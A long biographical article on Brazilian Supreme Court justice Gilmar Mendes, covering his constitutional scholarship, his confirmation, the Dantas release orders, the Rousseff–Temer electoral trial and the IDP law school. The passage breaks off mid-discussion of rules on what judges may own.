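# Gilmar Mendes: Brazilian Supreme Court justice, constitutional scholar and founder of IDP

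## Education, constitutional scholarship and appointment to the Supreme Federal Court

Gilmar Ferreira Mendes (born 30 December 1955 in Diamantino, Mato Grosso) is a Brazilian judge and constitutional scholar. He has sat on the Supreme Federal Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, or STF) since 20 June 2002 and has been its longest-serving member since July 2021. He has presided over the STF, the National Justice Council and the Superior Electoral Court, and he co-founded IDP, a private law school in Brasília. Before joining the court, he earned a doctorate in Germany with a thesis on constitutional review and served as Advocate-General of the Union, the federal government's chief lawyer, who defends it in court and advises the president.

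The STF has eleven seats. The president nominates each justice, and the Senate must approve the nominee by secret ballot with at least 41 of its 81 votes. Justices can serve until the compulsory retirement age, which was 70 when Mendes joined and rose to 75 in 2015. The STF is both Brazil's constitutional court and its final court of appeal on constitutional questions, so it can review a statute either directly or on appeal.

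In abstract review, the court judges a law without any individual dispute. In 2009, for example, it struck down the military dictatorship's press law at a political party's request. The party did not have to show that the law had harmed a particular journalist, and the ruling bound everyone. Concrete review starts from an individual case. In 2006, a prisoner sought a move to a less strict prison regime, which a 1990 statute on serious crimes forbade. The STF had to decide whether the ban was constitutional in order to resolve his case, and it ruled that the ban was unconstitutional. On the traditional view, though, that ruling settled only his case. Much of Mendes's scholarship concerns the relation between these two procedures, and as a judge he later tried to close the gap between them.

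### Brasília and Münster

Mendes graduated in law from the University of Brasília in 1978, under military rule. In *Jurisdicción constitucional de libertad para la libertad*, a lecture given in Buenos Aires, Mendes (2024) recalled that his class honoured Sobral Pinto, a lawyer famous for opposing the regime, and chose Mendes as its speaker. He said his generation had to work out how to change a harsh society with constitutional norms that had never had much effect. He took a largely procedural answer from post-war Europe. The Italian jurist Mauro Cappelletti had blamed the weakness of constitutional rights on the lack of special procedures for enforcing them. If Cappelletti was right, it matters a great deal who may bring a constitutional question to court and whom the ruling binds.

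José Carlos Moreira Alves, a justice of the STF, supervised Mendes's master's dissertation at Brasília, on the legal and political aspects of constitutional review. Accounts of its date differ slightly. In the Buenos Aires lecture, Mendes said that he wrote it "exactly" in 1987–1988, while ICJP's CV of him, *Ministro Gilmar Ferreira Mendes*, gives 1987 for the degree. The senator who reported on his nomination in 2002 also gave 1987, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 12ª Reunião Ordinária da Comissão de Constituição, Justiça e Cidadania* (2002). A week later, Mendes told senators that he had written the dissertation in 1986 and 1987.

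In the lecture, Mendes said that his dissertation's conclusions pointed out the Brazilian constituent assembly's preference for abstract review, even as a corrective to concrete review. The assembly finished its work in October 1988, so if the dissertation was complete in 1987, it could only have dealt with drafts of the constitution. The book that grew out of it, *Controle de Constitucionalidade*, appeared in 1990 and could cover the final text.

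Mendes went to Germany in 1988 and earned two degrees at the University of Münster, both under Hans-Uwe Erichsen. The first was his second master's degree, completed in 1989 with a thesis on the conditions for bringing an abstract review case before the German Federal Constitutional Court. The second was a doctorate, completed in 1990 with a thesis comparing abstract review in that court and in Brazil's Supreme Federal Court. Duncker & Humblot published the doctoral thesis in German in 1991, and Mendes translated it himself for the 1996 Brazilian edition, *Jurisdição Constitucional*.

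The two systems differed most plainly in who could request abstract review. In Germany, only the federal government, a state government or a large minority of the federal parliament could do so. In Brazil before 1988, only the Prosecutor-General could, and lawyers had argued for years about what should happen when he declined. Article 103 of the 1988 Constitution extended this right to governors, state assemblies, the bar, national unions and any party with a seat in Congress, among others.

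Mendes concluded that this changed the whole system. Brazil kept both kinds of review, but the emphasis had shifted to abstract review because almost any serious controversy could now reach the STF directly. He also drew a conclusion from this about the Senate's power, held since 1934, to suspend laws that the STF finds unconstitutional. José Eduardo Dutra, a Workers' Party (PT) senator who had read the thesis, said it called this power obsolete. Dutra preferred the view of the older jurist Pontes de Miranda that the Senate's role served a democratic purpose as one of the checks and balances. The exchange appears in the transcript of Mendes's confirmation hearing, Senado Federal's *Ata da 13ª Reunião Ordinária da Comissão de Constituição, Justiça e Cidadania* (2002).

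Mendes also translated Konrad Hesse's *The Normative Force of the Constitution*, a German classic that Brazilian lawyers often cite. He pointed out to Dutra that the PT's own lawyers cite it too. His most widely used book is probably the textbook *Curso de Direito Constitucional*, which he writes with Paulo Gonet Branco.

### The laws of 1999

Two 1999 statutes set the procedure for abstract review. Law 9.868 governs the direct action of unconstitutionality, through which the STF can strike down a law, and the declaratory action, through which it can confirm that a law is valid. The statute lets outside bodies submit arguments as friends of the court. It also allows two thirds of the justices to limit a ruling's effects in time, so that a law is void from a chosen date instead of from the day Congress passed it. Law 9.882 governs the "claim of non-compliance with a fundamental precept", which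 covers acts the other two actions cannot reach, such as laws older than the Constitution. The 2009 press law case used this action.

The main evidence for Mendes's part in drafting Laws 9.868 and 9.882 is his own testimony at the hearing. According to the Senado Federal transcript, the jurist Celso Bastos telephoned him during what they called the "guerrilla war of injunctions", when judges across the country were issuing contradictory orders on the same government measures. Bastos wrote a first text for what became Law 9.882, and Mendes, who already sat on the commission preparing the bill behind Law 9.868, revised it. A larger group, including Arnoldo Wald, Oscar Corrêa and Ives Gandra Martins, then agreed on a version and sent it to the STF. In Congress, the deputy Prisco Viana incorporated its approach into a much narrower bill that another deputy, Sandra Starling, had already introduced.

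The senators did not dispute this account, and Dutra had followed the bill closely enough to question him about a veto in it. The rapporteur wrote that Mendes had served on commissions of jurists that drafted important bills, which supports the account only loosely. It seems safe to call him one of several drafters of both laws, and an influential one, but not their author.

Congress had included a clause in Law 9.882 that let any citizen go straight to the STF, much as in Germany. President Fernando Henrique Cardoso vetoed it because it would swamp the court. Dutra observed that the German court received about ten thousand such complaints a year and nobody there proposed abolishing them. Mendes denied being behind the veto. He said he favoured giving citizens access, provided that someone could find a way to filter their cases. He added that the bodies listed in Article 103 already acted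 as a filter, since a citizen could take a question to the bar association or a union, which would then decide whether it deserved the court's time.

### From thesis to judgment: Reclamation 4335

The prisoner's case of 2006 gave Mendes a chance to apply his view of the Senate from the bench. After the STF's ruling, a judge in Rio Branco, in the state of Acre, refused to let other prisoners move to a milder regime. He reasoned that the ruling bound only the parties to it, and that the Senate had not suspended the statute. The public defender filed Reclamation 4335, a complaint that the lower court had disobeyed the STF, and Mendes was its rapporteur.

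The obstacle was Article 52(X) of the Constitution, which gives the Senate exclusive power to suspend, wholly or in part, the execution of a law that the STF has declared unconstitutional in a final decision. Lawyers had long understood this to mean that after the STF decides an individual case, the Senate may extend the result to everyone.

In his 2007 vote, Mendes argued that the Senate's role under Article 52(X) no longer served a purpose. The rule dated from 1934, when Brazil had no general abstract review. Since 1988 the STF had been able to suspend a statute for the whole country in a direct action, even by an interim order. He thought it made little sense for a decision by the same justices, on the same question and by the same majority, to apply to only one prisoner because the question arose in an individual case. Procedural law already partly reflected this view, since it allowed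 judges to dispose of appeals on the basis of earlier STF rulings. He concluded that Article 52(X) had undergone a "constitutional mutation", a change of meaning without a change of wording, so that the ruling itself now bound everyone and the Senate's task was to publicise it.

Critics replied that this reading in effect amended the constitution. They argued that suspending a law is different from publishing a judgment, and that treating the two as the same leaves the Senate with nothing to decide. Their second objection, which I think is harder to answer, concerned the binding precedent (*súmula vinculante*). A 2004 constitutional amendment had just created this way for the STF to make its case law binding without the Senate, and it required the votes of two thirds of the justices. If any majority ruling in a concrete case already bound everyone, the two-thirds requirement would serve little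 purpose.

Mendes's answers at the 2002 hearing give the critics some support. Asked about the judicial reform then before the Senate, he said he would extend binding effect to the STF's full-court rulings in concrete cases and remove the Senate's power in those cases. That sounds like a proposal for Congress to adopt, but five years later he was arguing that the change had already happened. His practical reason had not changed since the hearing, where he said that when the Senate does nothing, the STF must keep repeating its decision in every case that arrives.

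The court did not finish the case until March 2014, when it upheld the reclamation by six votes to four. The prisoners won, but the court did not adopt Mendes's reading of Article 52(X), which only one colleague, Eros Grau, had joined. The other four in the majority relied on a binding precedent on the same question of prison regimes, which the STF had issued in December 2009, after the case began.

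Later cases moved toward Mendes's position. In 2017, while judging direct actions about state bans on asbestos, the STF found a federal asbestos statute unconstitutional as a side issue and made that finding binding on everyone. Several justices now accepted that the Senate's role was to publicize such findings. Because these were abstract proceedings, the binding effect was easier to justify than in a prisoner's petition. In 2023 the court went further in cases about recurring taxes. It held that its rulings in appeals of "general repercussion", a filter that admits only questions of wide importance, automatically end the future effect of earlier final judgments that say the opposite. Its rulings in individual cases from before the filter existed do not have this force. The court has thus reached much of the result Mendes wanted, though partly through newer procedures and without any change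 to the 1988 text of Article 52(X).

### Government lawyer

Mendes began his practical career in the federal prosecution service, after coming first in its 1984 entrance examination. He soon went to work for the Prosecutor-General's office at the STF. He told senators that in this period he helped keep the Xingu indigenous park out of private hands, and that he and his superior, Sepúlveda Pertence, who later became an STF justice, faced a criminal complaint for it.

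When Mendes returned from Germany in 1990, a new Prosecutor-General assigned him to the lowest courts. Diplomats he knew from an earlier job at the foreign ministry brought him into President Fernando Collor's general secretariat instead, and he headed its legal office in 1991–1992. He then advised Nelson Jobim, rapporteur of the 1993–1994 constitutional revision, and worked at the Ministry of Justice. From 1996 to 2000 he was deputy head for legal affairs in the president's chief-of-staff office.

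Cardoso made him Advocate-General on 31 January 2000. Mendes found that dozens of federal agencies ran their own defence in court, often badly. He had his office take over the representation of 95 of them, including the federal highways department (DNER), and redeployed some 500 lawyers. One supportive senator cited savings to the treasury of more than 18 billion reais, but this figure came from the office's own annual report, so it warrants some caution.

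Mendes preferred to talk about cases the government stopped fighting. Some 600,000 lawsuits were pending over the FGTS, a compulsory savings fund for workers, when the STF settled the question in four of them. The government then extended the result by statute to about 58 million people, by his count. He also drafted the constitutional amendment that allowed federal small-claims courts, which were meant to resolve pension disputes in about six months. Those disputes had been taking up to ten years.

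He made enemies in the process, including some judges. He had spoken of a "judicial madhouse", and told senators that he meant a procedural system in which one judge could grant an order in the morning, another could quash it at night and a third could restore it the next day. He said he was not referring to anyone in particular.

On 8 August 2000, when Mendes was Advocate-General, the STF held that the holder of that office had no right to be tried by the STF in criminal cases. Twenty days later the government used a provisional measure, a decree with the force of law, to turn the office into a ministry, which gave its holder that right. Dutra asked Mendes whether this was legislation for his own benefit. Mendes answered that he had not drafted the clause, that it covered other offices too, and that the STF had since upheld it by nine votes to two. Dutra said the answer did not satisfy him.

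### The nomination of 2002

In April 2002, eight months before leaving office, Cardoso nominated Mendes to succeed Néri da Silveira. The best-known attack on the nomination came from Dalmo de Abreu Dallari, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, in the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* on 8 May. In the article, as quoted by IHU (2012), Dallari saw the choice of a high official subordinate to the president as a sign of an effort to benefit the president even after his term had ended. He also complained that the choice was reported before the seat was formally vacant, judged Mendes "far from" meeting the requirements of the post, and called on the legal community not to stay silent. Six years later, he still told IHU (2008) that the appointment was "absolutely inadequate" because Mendes had already shown traits unacceptable in a judge.

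The Constitution requires a justice to have notable legal learning and an unblemished reputation. Hardly anyone in the Senate questioned Mendes's learning. On the question of his reputation, Reginaldo Oscar de Castro, a former president of the bar, petitioned the Senate's constitution and justice committee on the morning of its first meeting, 8 May, to obtain court certificates of all lawsuits against him. Mendes called this an act of "institutional cowardice" and attacked Castro's own past.

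Mendes had already given the rapporteur a list of cases against him, which the Senate minutes reproduce. It included an action for administrative misconduct, which accused him of withholding an internal report on DNER payments from prosecutors, and two suits by a federal judge whom he had reported to the judge's superiors. There were also disciplinary proceedings at the bar. None had produced a decision against him, and the misconduct action was still pending when the Senate voted. The committee gave itself a week to study the papers.

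The hearing on 15 May lasted about four and a half hours. Jefferson Péres, of the opposition PDT, said he had never seen such a contentious nomination in more than seven years as a senator. He asked whether Mendes supported a "quarantine", a rule the committee had recently endorsed that would have kept recent holders of political office, including Mendes, off the STF. Péres asked twice, but Mendes listed the rule's defects instead of answering yes or no. Mendes's best argument was that Victor Nunes Leal had been close to President Juscelino Kubitschek and still judged his government's cases with complete correctness.

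On his closeness to Cardoso, Mendes said he worked for the president and was not his friend. He promised to recuse himself from cases in which he had given an opinion as Advocate-General, and to leave doubtful ones to the full court.

Dutra, who questioned him longest, raised press reports that the Advocate-General's office had paid IDP 32,400 reais for courses the previous year. Mendes read out an opinion from the federal ethics commission, which had found no legal or ethical conflict, and said he took no part in choosing which staff attended. He called the DNER action a set-up and said prosecutors had held the report since August 2000, before anyone accused him of hiding it. As evidence, he read from e-mails in which prosecutors, angry with him over imports of genetically modified maize, discussed whether a "little" misconduct suit might be useful. The e-mails show that some prosecutors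 were hostile to him, but not whether he should have handed over the report when they asked.

Mendes had many eminent supporters, including the Portuguese constitutional scholars Jorge Miranda and J. J. Gomes Canotilho and several jurists who had drafted the 1999 laws with him. Dutra, who opposed him, submitted a petition from members of São Paulo's law faculty supporting Dallari. Senator José Fogaça blamed the hostility to Mendes on law firms and private interests that could no longer win easily against the state. Dutra replied that this did not describe him. He did not dispute Mendes's learning, and the PT had voted for Cardoso's two earlier nominees. He objected that Mendes thought the Constitution should adapt to governments, rather than governments to the Constitution, and would act for Cardoso on the court.

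Probably none of this changed a vote. The chairman, Bernardo Cabral, opened the ballot when Dutra was just beginning his questions, and overruled Dutra's protest. Several senators voted and left. The Senado Federal transcript records a final count of 16 votes in favour and 6 against. The full Senate approved Mendes later that month by 57 to 15.

### Was he the least supported nominee?

At least three later nominees were confirmed with less Senate support than Mendes, though accounts of the court often call him the least supported nominee the Senate has ever approved. That may have been true in 2002. *Senate confirms new Supreme Court justice* (Jungmann, 2015) reported that senators confirmed Luiz Edson Fachin by 52 votes to 27 in May 2015. André Mendonça, like Mendes a former Advocate-General, was confirmed by 47 votes to 32 in December 2021, according to the news site Congresso em Foco.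 Flávio Dino was confirmed in December 2023 by 47 votes to 31 with two abstentions, which Congresso em Foco ranked as the second-tightest result in twenty years.

| Nominee | Year | Committee | Full Senate | Share against in full Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmar Mendes | 2002 | 16–6 | 57–15 | 21% |
| Luiz Edson Fachin | 2015 | 20–7 | 52–27 | 34% |
| André Mendonça | 2021 | 18–9 | 47–32 | 41% |
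| Flávio Dino | 2023 | 17–10 | 47–31 | 40% |

*Shares leave out abstentions.*

All three later nominees had fewer votes in favour and more against. The gap is smaller in committee, where Mendes did slightly worse than Fachin, with 27 per cent of votes against him compared with 26 per cent. His nomination stood out because of its timing, as Péres had not seen one as contentious in more than seven years in the Senate. In 2008 the same committee unanimously backed Mendes for the presidency of the National Justice Council, with 21 votes in favour, according to the Senado Federal minutes.

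## President of the Supreme Court, the National Justice Council and the electoral court

Mendes became president of the STF on 23 April 2008 and served the usual two years. The president decides which cases the full court hears and when, chairs its sessions, and handles urgent requests alone while the court is in recess. But a draw determines which justice leads a new case, and the president has one vote in a judgment, like each of the other ten justices.

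The president of the Supreme Court (STF) also chairs the National Justice Council (CNJ), which supervises the administration and discipline of Brazil's courts. The council's fifteen members hold most of its power jointly. According to the CNJ's *Relatório Anual* (2010), the full council can transfer judges or force them to retire, and can issue rules and set targets for the courts. The president calls the meetings and carries out the decisions. A separate inspector from the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) looks into complaints against judges. The council cannot change the outcome of a lawsuit, and the STF held in 2005 that the council has no authority over the STF.

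Mendes also led the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) twice, in 2006 and from 2016 to 2018. Three of its seven members come from the STF, two from the STJ and two from the bar. Its president, always one of the STF justices, controls the agenda and has one vote.

### Two orders to free Daniel Dantas

In April 2008 *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that the Federal Police were investigating the financier Daniel Dantas, who controlled the Opportunity group, for suspected financial crimes. According to STF's *Habeas Corpus 95.009-4 São Paulo* (2008), the article prompted his lawyers to go to court before the police had arrested anyone, seeking access to the file and an order protecting Dantas and his sister Verônica from arrest. A regional court and the STJ turned them down, and the petition reached Eros Grau at the STF.

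On 7 July Fausto De Sanctis, a federal judge in São Paulo, ordered five days of temporary detention for Dantas and others. The police made the arrests the next day, in an operation they called Satiagraha. The STF was in recess, so the lawyers' new request went to Mendes as president. It is unclear how much Grau had already decided. According to the federal prosecution service (MPF, 2008), Grau had refused interim relief before the recess, while Mendes described the request as still waiting for the prosecutors' opinion. If the prosecutors' account is right, Mendes was revisiting a colleague's refusal, although the arrests had since changed the facts.

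De Sanctis had explained that two men, apparently acting for Dantas, had offered a police officer money to leave Dantas and his relatives out of the inquiry. He wanted to learn more about the offer and question the suspects before they could compare accounts or destroy evidence.

Mendes freed Dantas, his sister and nine associates late on 9 July. In the order, STF's *Med. Caut. em Habeas Corpus 95.009-4 São Paulo* (2008), he argued that Brazilian law does not allow detention just for questioning. Suspects normally answer questions without being detained, and he compared the arrests to the "detention for inquiries" that police used under the previous constitution. Investigators could compare testimony with seized papers at any time. The police had also told De Sanctis that day that only two search warrants were outstanding.

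The point about the warrants seems the strongest. De Sanctis had written that he was not detaining anyone merely to take a statement, and that he feared tampering. That fear was a weaker reason for detention once the police had most of what they were looking for, though suspects can still agree on a story after a search.

Dantas left custody at 5.30 the next morning, according to his lawyers, six hours after Mendes's order. Later that day De Sanctis sent him back, this time under preventive detention. Such detention has no fixed term, but the judge needs proof of a crime, sufficient signs that the suspect took part, and a reason such as the risk of flight. De Sanctis cited papers from Dantas's house and about 1.28 million reais that police had found at the home of Hugo Chicaroni, one of the alleged go-betweens. He thought Dantas's money and foreign contacts made flight more likely. He added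 that jailing the go-betweens while Dantas went free would discredit criminal justice.

Mendes released Dantas again on 11 July. His second order has the same title as the first, STF's *Med. Caut. em Habeas Corpus 95.009-4 São Paulo* (2008), and is much harsher about the judge. Mendes found no concrete act suggesting that Dantas meant to flee. Chicaroni's statement mentioned Dantas only as the controller of Opportunity, and the papers were unsigned, vague and dated from 2004. De Sanctis already knew about the alleged bribe when he chose temporary detention, and at that time he thought the evidence too thin for preventive detention. Mendes concluded that the new arrest was an indirect way of disobeying the STF, and noted that another justice, Celso de Mello, had recently had to repeat an order to the same judge.

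Critics objected that the case should not have been before Mendes. Under the rule Súmula 691, the STF does not hear habeas corpus petitions against a higher court's refusal of interim relief, and the STJ had refused only interim relief. Mendes relied on an exception the STF's panels had already made for plainly unlawful detention. The second order went further, because neither intermediate court had examined the preventive detention. Mendes replied that the lawyers had asked from the start for protection against any arrest in the investigation.

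He also had copies of the second order sent to the regional court's president and to three bodies that oversee federal judges, including the CNJ's inspectorate. In response, 134 federal judges signed a manifesto expressing indignation, as they saw no plausible reason to investigate a judge for holding a particular view of a case. Mendes denied that he had asked for an investigation, and the order does not request one. But he chaired one of the bodies that received a copy, so the judges had some reason to take it as a warning.

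On 6 November 2008 the full court upheld the release by nine votes to one, with Marco Aurélio Mello dissenting. The vote makes it hard to present the release orders as one justice's favour, but it came months later and does not settle whether Mendes should have intervened so early. The court had already adopted a binding precedent restricting the use of handcuffs, weeks after television showed Satiagraha suspects wearing them.

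De Sanctis convicted Dantas of bribery that December and sentenced him to ten years in prison. In June 2011 an STJ panel annulled the case because agents of Brazil's intelligence agency, ABIN, had taken part irregularly in the police investigation. Two of the five judges, Gilson Dipp and Laurita Vaz, voted to reject Dantas's petition, according to STJ's *Habeas Corpus nº 149.250* (2011). The annulment concerned how investigators gathered evidence, so it does not show whether Mendes's reasons for releasing Dantas in 2008 were sound.

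### The wiretap claim

At the end of August 2008, the magazine *Veja* printed the transcript of a 15 July telephone call between Mendes and Senator Demóstenes Torres, and attributed the recording to ABIN. Both men confirmed that the transcript was accurate. Mendes, who had written in his first order that procedural rights separate the rule of law from a police state, said that secretly recording the president of the STF belonged in a totalitarian regime. He demanded an explanation from President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. On 1 September Lula suspended ABIN's leadership, including its director, Paulo Lacerda, who had run the Federal Police until the previous year. Lacerda denied that the agency had tapped the call, but he never returned to the post.

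The Federal Police looked for a recording and for whoever had made it, and found neither. An accurate transcript suggests that somebody listened in, or that one side's account reached the magazine some other way, but it does not show that ABIN was responsible. Mendes was entitled to demand an investigation, but Lacerda lost his position over an unproven accusation.

### Goal 2

In February 2009 the heads of Brazil's courts met in Belo Horizonte and adopted ten targets under the CNJ's guidance. The best known, Goal 2, was to identify every undecided case filed by 31 December 2005 and decide it by the end of 2009. Mendes presented the goal as a commitment to deliver justice within a reasonable time.

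Goal 2 covered 4,485,423 old cases, a small part of the courts' work. About 68 million cases were in progress in 2007, according to CNJ's *Balanço de 1 ano de gestão* (2009). In CNJ's *Metas de Nivelamento do Poder Judiciário 2009* (2010), the courts reported deciding 2,637,222 of the Goal 2 cases in 2009, or 59 per cent. By mid-February 2010 the count had reached 2,724,277, or 61 per cent. This count is the usual source for the figure of 2.72 million. The last column below gives the position in CNJ's *Relatório Final das Metas Nacionais do Poder Judiciário 2011* (2011).

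| Courts | Cases covered | Decided by February 2010 | Share | Share in 2011 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 3,823,520 | 2,244,845 | 59% | 73% |
| Federal | 449,544 | 287,748 | 64% | 89% |
| Labour | 104,990 | 98,374 | 94% | 97% |
| National higher courts | 101,856 | 88,300 | 87% | 99% |
| Electoral and military | 5,513 | 5,010 | 91% | 97% |
| All | 4,485,423 | 2,724,277 | 61% | 76% |

*The 2011 shares reflect later additions to and removals from the list of cases.*

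The courts therefore missed the target by a wide margin, and about 1.1 million of these cases were still undecided in the 2011 figures. Most of the shortfall was in the state courts, where results varied widely. Rio de Janeiro had the most old cases of any state, about 916,000, and decided 82 per cent of them in 2009. Bahia decided 31 per cent of its 624,000, and by February 2010 it held nearly a quarter of the country's remaining Goal 2 cases.

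Mendes (2010) recalled in *The Judiciary's response* that most people had reacted to the goal with disbelief, and he called the numbers convincing. They show a great deal of activity, but the courts supplied the figures and counted cases as "decided" even when the parties could still appeal. A plaintiff who had waited since 2003 might therefore have a judgment in 2009 but still no money.

The pace also fell once the deadline passed. Courts reported about 87,000 decisions in the first seven weeks of 2010, a weekly rate roughly a quarter of the 2009 average. The comparison exaggerates the drop somewhat, because January is a slow month in Brazilian courts and some courts reported no new decisions.

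The CNJ made annual targets a permanent part of court management, and complaints about them continued. A commenter in a document from the Amazonas state court, TJAM (2020), argued that later targets put numbers first and make judgments worse. The commenter would apply them only to simple and repetitive cases, and thought they pushed other work into the following year. This criticism applies less to Goal 2 than to most targets, because Goal 2 directed judges to the cases that had waited longest instead of rewarding quick disposal of easy new ones. However, its figures do not measure the quality of the decisions, so they cannot show whether it made judgments worse.

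### The prison reviews

In August 2008 the CNJ began sending teams of judges and court staff to search prisoners' files for people who were overdue for release or a move to a milder regime. In slides on the state of Paraíba, CNJ (2009) described a mother of eight who had spent more than a year in prison without good reason. A federal court had cancelled the order for her arrest in September 2008, but a duty judge kept her in custody because of another sentence, overlooking that it was non-custodial. The time limit for punishing that offence had also run out, as a court recognised a month later. She went home on 14 September 2009, after the review team found her file.

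The Paraíba team examined 6,336 files and freed 770 people, about one for every eight files. Of those freed, 319 were still awaiting a final judgment. National totals often combine Mendes's term with those of his successors. J1 Diário reported more than 400,000 files and at least 45,000 releases between 2008 and mid-2023, a similar rate of about one in nine. Mendes has said that more than 20,000 people were freed in his own two years. Many of these people had been rightly imprisoned but had since served their sentences or qualified for release.

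Mendes visited prisons himself. In an interview published by IHU (2013), he recalled finding a man with an open abdomen at Pedrinhas, in Maranhão, and prisoners in Espírito Santo living in a shipping container, where those above relieved themselves on those below. He blamed a chain of authorities that included prosecutors and the courts.

The reviews are probably his best answer to the complaint that he worried about detention only when a banker was detained. They applied the argument of the Dantas orders, that the state must justify each day in custody, to people with few lawyers and no publicity. These people did not get answers as quickly as Dantas, who twice had one from the president of the STF within about a day. The reviews have continued since Mendes's presidency ended. A recent round, described in the CNJ's *Relatório do Mutirão Processual Penal 2025* (2025), included people punished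 for possessing up to 40 grams of cannabis for their own use.

### The clash with Joaquim Barbosa

On 22 April 2009 the STF was discussing a Paraná law that had brought employees of private notary offices into the state pension system. The court had struck the law down in 2006 and now had to decide whether to limit the ruling's effects in time, which the 1999 statute allowed if two thirds of the justices agreed. Mendes, the rapporteur, favoured a limit, which would have protected some existing pensions. Joaquim Barbosa complained that the court had never properly discussed who would benefit. Mendes replied that he had set everything out and that Barbosa had missed the session. Barbosa said he had been on leave.

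The argument resumed later in the session, which the court's television channel was broadcasting live. Barbosa said he paid attention to the consequences of his decisions, and Mendes told him that Barbosa was in no position to lecture anyone. Barbosa then accused Mendes of "destroying the justice system of this country" and told him to go out into the street. When Mendes said he was already there, Barbosa answered that Mendes was in the media, ruining the judiciary's credibility. He added that Mendes was not talking to his "henchmen" in his home state of Mato Grosso. Mendes demanded respect and soon closed the session.

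Barbosa offered no evidence for his remark about henchmen. His criticism of Mendes's media presence was more specific, and some judges and lawyers shared it. As president, Mendes gave many interviews, often on subjects that could come before the court. He saw speaking for the judiciary as part of the job.

Eight of their colleagues met after the session and signed a short statement. They reaffirmed their confidence in and respect for Mendes as president and regretted the episode, but did not mention Barbosa. The only other justice, Ellen Gracie, was travelling. The court cancelled the next day's session, and Mendes denied that there was a crisis. He lost on the pensions. A majority refused to limit the 2006 ruling because nobody had asked for a limit before the original judgment.

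### The electoral court and the Rousseff–Temer trial

Mendes first presided over the TSE for a few months in early 2006, after Carlos Velloso retired. Marco Aurélio Mello succeeded him and oversaw that year's general election. Mendes's second presidency began on 12 May 2016, the day the Senate suspended President Dilma Rousseff to try her for impeachment. Her vice-president, Michel Temer, became acting president, then president at the end of August.

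The most important case pending before the TSE concerned them both. After narrowly losing the 2014 election, Aécio Neves's party, the PSDB, accused the winning ticket of abusing political and economic power. It alleged, among other things, that bribes from contractors of the state oil company Petrobras had helped pay for the campaign. Brazilians elect a president and vice-president together, so a ruling against the ticket would remove Temer even though Rousseff had already left office.

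The case had almost ended in early 2015, when its first rapporteur, Maria Thereza de Assis Moura, dismissed one of the PSDB's actions for lack of initial evidence. Mendes, then the TSE's vice-president, led the effort to revive it, arguing that the Petrobras allegations were serious enough for the court to gather evidence. The TSE agreed by five votes to two in October 2015.

The new rapporteur, Herman Benjamin, gathered a great deal of evidence. In early 2017 he heard testimony from executives of the construction company Odebrecht, who described secret payments to the campaign. When the trial resumed on 6 June, the main dispute was whether the court could use this testimony. Lawyers for Rousseff and Temer argued that it introduced new accusations after the constitutional deadline for contesting an election, which is fifteen days after the winners receive their certificates. Benjamin replied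 that Odebrecht was a Petrobras contractor and so fell within the original complaint. He also cited a 1990 statute that lets electoral judges consider facts the parties have not raised.

On 9 June the court acquitted the ticket by four votes to three. Napoleão Nunes Maia Filho, Admar Gonzaga and Tarcísio Vieira de Carvalho Neto voted to exclude the Odebrecht evidence and acquit. Luiz Fux and Rosa Weber sided with Benjamin. Mendes voted last and broke the tie in favour of acquittal. He held that the court had to keep to the original complaint and that judges should not lightly replace an elected president. Three weeks earlier, the publication of a secretly recorded conversation between Temer and a businessman had led to demands for the president's resignation, and Mendes said it was not the TSE's job to resolve the country's political crisis.

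Critics accused Mendes of changing his position once a president he got on with was in office. Benjamin made the point more mildly during the trial, reading from Mendes's 2015 vote to justify the wide search for evidence. Mendes answered that, "modesty aside", the case existed only because of his efforts. He said he had wanted the court to investigate how the campaign was financed and had never committed to removing anyone.

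The two votes are compatible, since a judge can order an investigation and then find the charge unproved. A conviction in 2015 would have removed Temer along with Rousseff, which makes a purely partisan explanation of his votes less convincing. His position on the evidence is weaker, because he had pressed for an inquiry into contractors' money and then voted to disregard much of what it found about one of the largest contractors. The deadline he relied on had already passed when he argued for that inquiry. Temer remained president until the term ended on 1 January 2019.

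## IDP and the Lisbon Forum

Throughout these presidencies Mendes kept a stake in IDP, the law school that senators had asked him about in 2002. IDP was a tiny business then, but now has around 1,500 students, according to The Rio Times' *Gilmar Mendes and Brazil’s Supreme Court (STF)*. It also co-organises a yearly conference in Lisbon that much of Brazil's legal and political elite attends.

### From one classroom to two campuses

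Mendes founded the Instituto Brasiliense de Direito Público in April 1998 with Paulo Gonet Branco, a federal prosecutor and later his textbook co-author, and Inocêncio Mártires Coelho, a former prosecutor. All three taught at the University of Brasília. Gonet told Correio Braziliense (2023) that the capital had the country's highest courts but no large centre for specialised legal study. Mendes recalled that at the time he had not imagined joining the STF.

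The education ministry's file on the school, the Conselho Nacional de Educação's *Parecer CNE/CES 0040/2003* (2003), describes a limited company with three partners. Its stated purpose was to promote legal teaching and research, publish specialised studies and train legal professionals. It had run short courses and conferences since 1998, and in 2001 it began teaching a postgraduate course in public law under an agreement with a university in Rio de Janeiro. It was now applying to offer that course in its own name. It had one classroom, four computers, about a thousand law books and eight teachers for 48 students. Mendes, who had joined the STF a few months earlier, taught constitutional review and constitutional remedies. The council approved the application unanimously in February 2003.

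IDP started an academic master's in constitutional law in 2007 and a doctorate in 2019, by which time it had awarded 160 master's degrees, according to IDP's *Proposta e Descrição do Curso* (2023). It moved into its own building in 2010 and later added a branch in São Paulo and a second campus in Brasília, where it teaches subjects such as economics, architecture, journalism and software engineering. The institute changed its name to Instituto Brasileiro de Ensino, Desenvolvimento e Pesquisa, keeping its initials but dropping the reference to law. Its current programmes include a professional master's in public administration, which IDP (2026) describes as combining administration, political science, law and economics. Its research centres include CEDIS, which works on law and the internet.

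IDP's official evaluations are respectable. The ministry renewed the accreditation of its law and public administration school in April 2016 (IDP, 2020). CAPES, the ministry's agency for postgraduate education, raised the constitutional law programme to grade 4 in its last four-year evaluation before 2019. The scale runs to 7, and a programme normally needs a 4 to offer a doctorate. Mendes told Correio Braziliense that people now see the institute as a "seal of quality". The CAPES grade supports the more modest claim that by 2019 IDP had a sound research programme but not yet one of the country's best.

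### What a judge may own

Article 95 of the Constitution forbids judges to hold any other post except in teaching. The Organic Law of the Judiciary, a 1979 statute, allows a judge to teach at a public or private university if the subject is related to the job and the hours are compatible, but not to take part in the school's administrative or technical management. It also forbids judges to engage in commerce or join a commercial company, except as a shareholder.

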